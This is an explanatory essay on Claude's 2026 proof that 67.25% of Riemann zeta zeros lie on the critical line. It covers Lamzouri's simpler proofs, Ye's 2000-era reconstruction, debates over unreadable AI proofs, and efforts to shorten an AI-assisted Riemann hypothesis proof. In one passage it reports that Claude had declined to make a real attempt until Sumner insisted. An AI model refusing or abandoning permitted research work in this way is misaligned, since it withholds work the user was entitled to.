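Alpöge and Furman write that Goldston, Suriajaya and their co-authors posed the question that the theorem answers, but their actual question was more cautious. In September 2025, Goldston asked on his website whether one could beat the 41.7% record by first assuming some extra property of the zeros that is not directly connected to being on the line (Goldston 2025). Goldston and Suriajaya then identified the negative terms as the remaining obstacle and asked what would follow without them, whereas Claude's argument works with those terms still there.

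Journals had little interest in this line of work at the time. Goldston wrote that two of the papers were getting quick rejections, mainly because they were relatively simple, with short proofs and easily stated results. Alpöge and Furman credit one of them, among other papers, with posing the question. Referees had held brevity against the human papers, which is a little awkward now that mathematicians complain that AI proofs are too long and complicated to learn from.

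The Claude paper is inconsistent about who its author is. Alpöge and Furman are on the byline of the 21 August version, but a later section still describes the author as a large language model. The acknowledgements call Sumner the human co-author "in every meaningful sense", although he is not on the byline and left the mathematics to Claude. He contributed by insisting on a real attempt after Claude had declined, and later by asking for two thirds when it had one half. The people on a byline are also responsible for mistakes, and Alpöge and Furman accept that role.

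James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields medalist, praised Anthropic's announcement for its restraint and for crediting earlier work, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. His praise seems fair, though the credit was incomplete. Anthropic had to add Aryan's name afterwards, and Ye has since traced the unconditional treatment of pair correlation to a still earlier paper by M. Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu.

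### Lamzouri's debt to Claude

Lamzouri told Live Science that his new approach to the problem was "of course, inspired by Claude". He compared the two proofs to two ways of excavating an archaeological site. In his analogy, big machines extract the treasure because people want the artifact, while humans usually dig carefully because they want to understand how it came to be buried there.

The comparison with a mechanical digger is too hard on Claude in one respect. A digger ruins the site for everyone who comes later, but Claude's proof didn't get in the way of later work, and its reference list helped show where to look. When Lamzouri turned to those articles, he knew that a proof existed, what percentage it gave and which results it combined. He also seems to have read more of the Claude paper than the story of giving up after a couple of hours suggests. His September paper restates Claude's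 formula for the sum of squares, with its window and sampling points, and explains how the two proofs differ.

Lamzouri's October paper, on isolated zeros, includes a notice that it "contains no AI generated text or ideas". Its new ideas, such as treating two very close zeros as one double zero, are his own. But they extend the September proof, which he says Claude inspired, and that proof's central inequality gives the same bound as Claude's. It would be natural to say that the October paper builds indirectly on Claude's argument, even if Lamzouri used no AI in writing it.

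Live Science overstates the September proof when it says in its headline that Claude's failed attempt led Lamzouri to "a breakthrough". Claude made the jump from 40.75% to 67.25%, which Lamzouri himself calls the "breakthrough result". He describes his own contribution as a conceptually simpler approach. Of his two new bounds, one also follows easily from Claude's inequality, and the other needed only a new constant in the same argument.

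The word fits the October paper better. Its figure of 31% for combinations of two L-functions was a very large improvement, and it answered Gonek and Sahay's question about isolated zeros, which Angón and colleagues answered independently. The headline cannot have referred to those results, because Lamzouri had told Live Science only that he had ideas he hoped to develop.

### What other mathematicians valued

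Maynard told Scientific American in August that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude's result seemed to provide one. He later told Live Science that this mattered more to him than the percentage, because the new ideas interact more directly with the problem. Decades of work on mollifiers had brought only small gains, which supports his view. The percentage was superseded in November, when the proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed that all the nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line.

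Maynard also said in August that he saw no way to get from approaches like this one to the Riemann hypothesis. Claude helped prove the hypothesis three months later, but apparently by a different method. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes a proof that adapts ideas from the Weil conjectures to the integers and uses long chains of theta lifts, but it describes nothing like the rank–trace inequality. Theta lifts carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another.

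Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw the August result as evidence that AI can do interesting research, not only solve the specific problems people give it. The first result, a proportion of one half, is good evidence for this because no person had asked for a proportion, and the agent that found it was following instructions from another copy of Claude. The step to two thirds is weaker evidence because Sumner named the target.

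Maynard said that Lamzouri's proof "reframes everything in a conceptually clearer way" for people in the field. Others seem to agree. Within weeks, Wang called it "different and more direct" and applied it to short intervals. But Claude's proof has been useful too. Knausgård starts from a lemma about matrices that contains the rank–trace inequality as a special case, and Angón and colleagues combine ideas from both proofs. So experts could work with Claude's proof once they had separated the inequality from the technical material around it.

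### Could someone have proved it in 2000?

Ye's paper, dated 16 November 2026, begins by noting that Bombieri lectured on his work on Weil's form at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in the spring of 2000, while Murty and Zaharescu were there finishing their paper on pair correlation. Ye concludes that someone could have combined the two papers then and proved, 26 years before Claude, that more than two thirds of the zeros are on the line, and gives a proof.

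The first half of the proof computes the pair correlation sum. Ye adapts a contour argument of Murty and Zaharescu, which evaluates the sum of $y^\rho$ over the zeros between heights $T$ and $2T$. When $y$ is close to a prime power $n$, the main term comes from $n$ alone. Squaring the sum and integrating over $y$ gives the pair correlation sum, with no weight to remove afterwards. The error terms are small enough only if the window has width $b<1$. For the Montgomery–Taylor window shrunk to that width, the proportion of zeros that are simple and on the line is at least

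$$2-\frac{1.0061}{b}-0.3214\,b.$$

This is 59.3% for $b=0.9$ and 66.6% for $b=0.99$. It tends to 67.25% as $b$ approaches 1, so the restriction does not lower the limiting percentage.

The second half uses Bombieri's way of counting directions and the same split into $P$ and $Q$ as Claude's proof, but it replaces von Neumann's inequality with a simpler step. Let $n$ be the number of simple zeros on the critical line, and let $Q_-$ be the part of $Q$ formed from the absolute values of its negative eigenvalues.

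Let $E$ be the projection onto the directions that $P$ occupies. Expanding $\|P-Q_--E\|^2\ge0$ gives

$$\|P-Q_-\|^2\ge n-2\operatorname{tr}Q_-.$$

Ye treats the positive eigenvalues of $Q$ as Claude did and obtains the inequality that Claude and Lamzouri had proved by different methods.

This shows that the theorem could have been proved with the methods available in 2000. It is weaker evidence that anyone was close to finding it. Bombieri and Murty–Zaharescu supplied the ingredients, but Ye supplies the inequality that combines them, with the same split and constants as Claude's. The functions Ye attaches to the zeros are essentially Lamzouri's waves. Ye's introduction credits the result to Alpöge and Furman, who used Claude, but the reference list contains only the two older papers.

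Ye also knew in advance that the combination would work and what number it should give. A mathematician in 2000 would have had to guess that a sum about the vertical gaps between zeros could locate them horizontally. Goldston and Suriajaya, leading experts on the subject, needed almost two years to see that it could.

Claude's first argument combined the two papers even more simply. It used only the positive directions and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which undergraduates learn, and it gave one half. That would have easily beaten the record in 2000, Conrey's 40.88%. The argument needed only a few lines of linear algebra beyond the two papers, but nobody wrote them, even though the authors were in the same building. Claude's contribution was knowing which two papers to combine, which seems to have been the hard part.

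### What is a proof worth if nobody understands it?

Live Science contrasts the zeta result with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Live Science argues that such a proof has little value for mathematicians if people cannot understand it or find anything useful in it.

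Some mathematicians made similar complaints in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). They believed the 166-page proof was correct, but Maynard said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his research, said the paper was "not written for humans" and that they could not yet learn much from it. He thought it could help the field after some serious rewriting.

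Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, has a different worry. *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* (Metz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the effort of solving a problem is itself instructive. He compares AI solutions to machines that lift the weights for you at the gym.

The claim about little value confuses what follows from a theorem with what people learn from its proof. Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l'hypothèse de Riemann* reported that nobody understood how the proof of the Riemann hypothesis worked when Alpöge released it. Yet every theorem that had assumed the hypothesis became unconditional at once, including the old bound of 19/27 for simple zeros. Much less depends on the answer to the Navier–Stokes problem. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, told NPR that deeper insight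 into the equations would probably yield new tools for understanding fluids. An unreadable proof does not provide those tools.

Few results depended on the 67.25% figure either, so most of the value of Claude's proof had to come from its ideas. Lamzouri's experience shows that someone can get ideas from a proof they find unreadable. He learned from Claude's proof that the obstacle could be overcome and which articles to read. His experience also answers part of Tao's worry, because he still did the exercise himself and came away with new ideas.

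The case is weaker evidence about really opaque proofs. Claude's argument has a central inequality that fits on one line, experts had already isolated the obstacle, and a published theorem could replace the longest calculation. Readers of a proof without those advantages may have much less to start from.

### Simplifying the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The November proof is a harder test. Alpöge first released only Lean code, about 17 million lines, and told readers he felt guilty about giving no explanation. He also said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026) reports that he later admitted this was a joke and apologised, though MeteoWeb was still repeating the figure in December. Other mathematicians soon produced shorter versions and explanations.

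| Date | Who | Form | Complete proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge, with Claude | 17 million lines of Lean | yes |
| 22 November | Michael Rubinstein, with Claude, Codex and Gemini | 265 pages of prose | no |
| 25 November | Luke Sernau and colleagues, with Claude | two Lean versions, of about 300,000 and 76,000 lines | yes |
| 2 December | Olga Holtz, with ChatGPT | 6 pages of prose | no |

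Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic made the code more than 200 times shorter in five days. This was safer than shortening an ordinary proof because Lean could check that the argument was still valid after every change. But as Techno-Science points out, shorter code is not necessarily easy to understand. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, is trying to explain the ideas in prose, and several intermediate results still lack a readable proof.

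Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, explains one part of the argument in full. She takes a weighted sum over primes and samples it at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, giving the sample at $j^4$ the weight $4j^3$. That weight is roughly the distance to the next fourth power, so the weighted samples approximate an average over all numbers. She proves that if this average stays below a certain rate of growth, the Riemann hypothesis is true, because any zero off the critical line would make it oscillate too strongly. She does not prove that the average stays below that rate, so the reader still has to rely on the Lean proof for that.

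Lamzouri got further with the 67.25% theorem. Thirty days after Anthropic announced it, he had a complete proof that specialists could read, which used a published theorem for the sum over primes. He was also working with a much smaller argument, built from tools already familiar in his field.

Techno-Science reports that the shortened Lean proofs also cover a generalised Riemann hypothesis, for a larger family of functions, although Xu still treated the generalised hypothesis as an assumption. The usual form of that hypothesis includes Dirichlet L-functions. If the Lean version does too, all the zeros of those functions are on their critical line, and the unconditional bounds of Claude and Lamzouri are no longer needed there either. Bombieri and Hejhal's 34.5% for combinations of two L-functions would also become unconditional and improve on Lamzouri's 31%.

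Lamzouri expects AI to make discoveries in other areas of mathematics, as it did in his, while people continue to push for understanding. Work on the Riemann hypothesis is already less neatly divided, because Sernau, Rubinstein and Holtz all used AI to simplify or explain what AI had helped to find.
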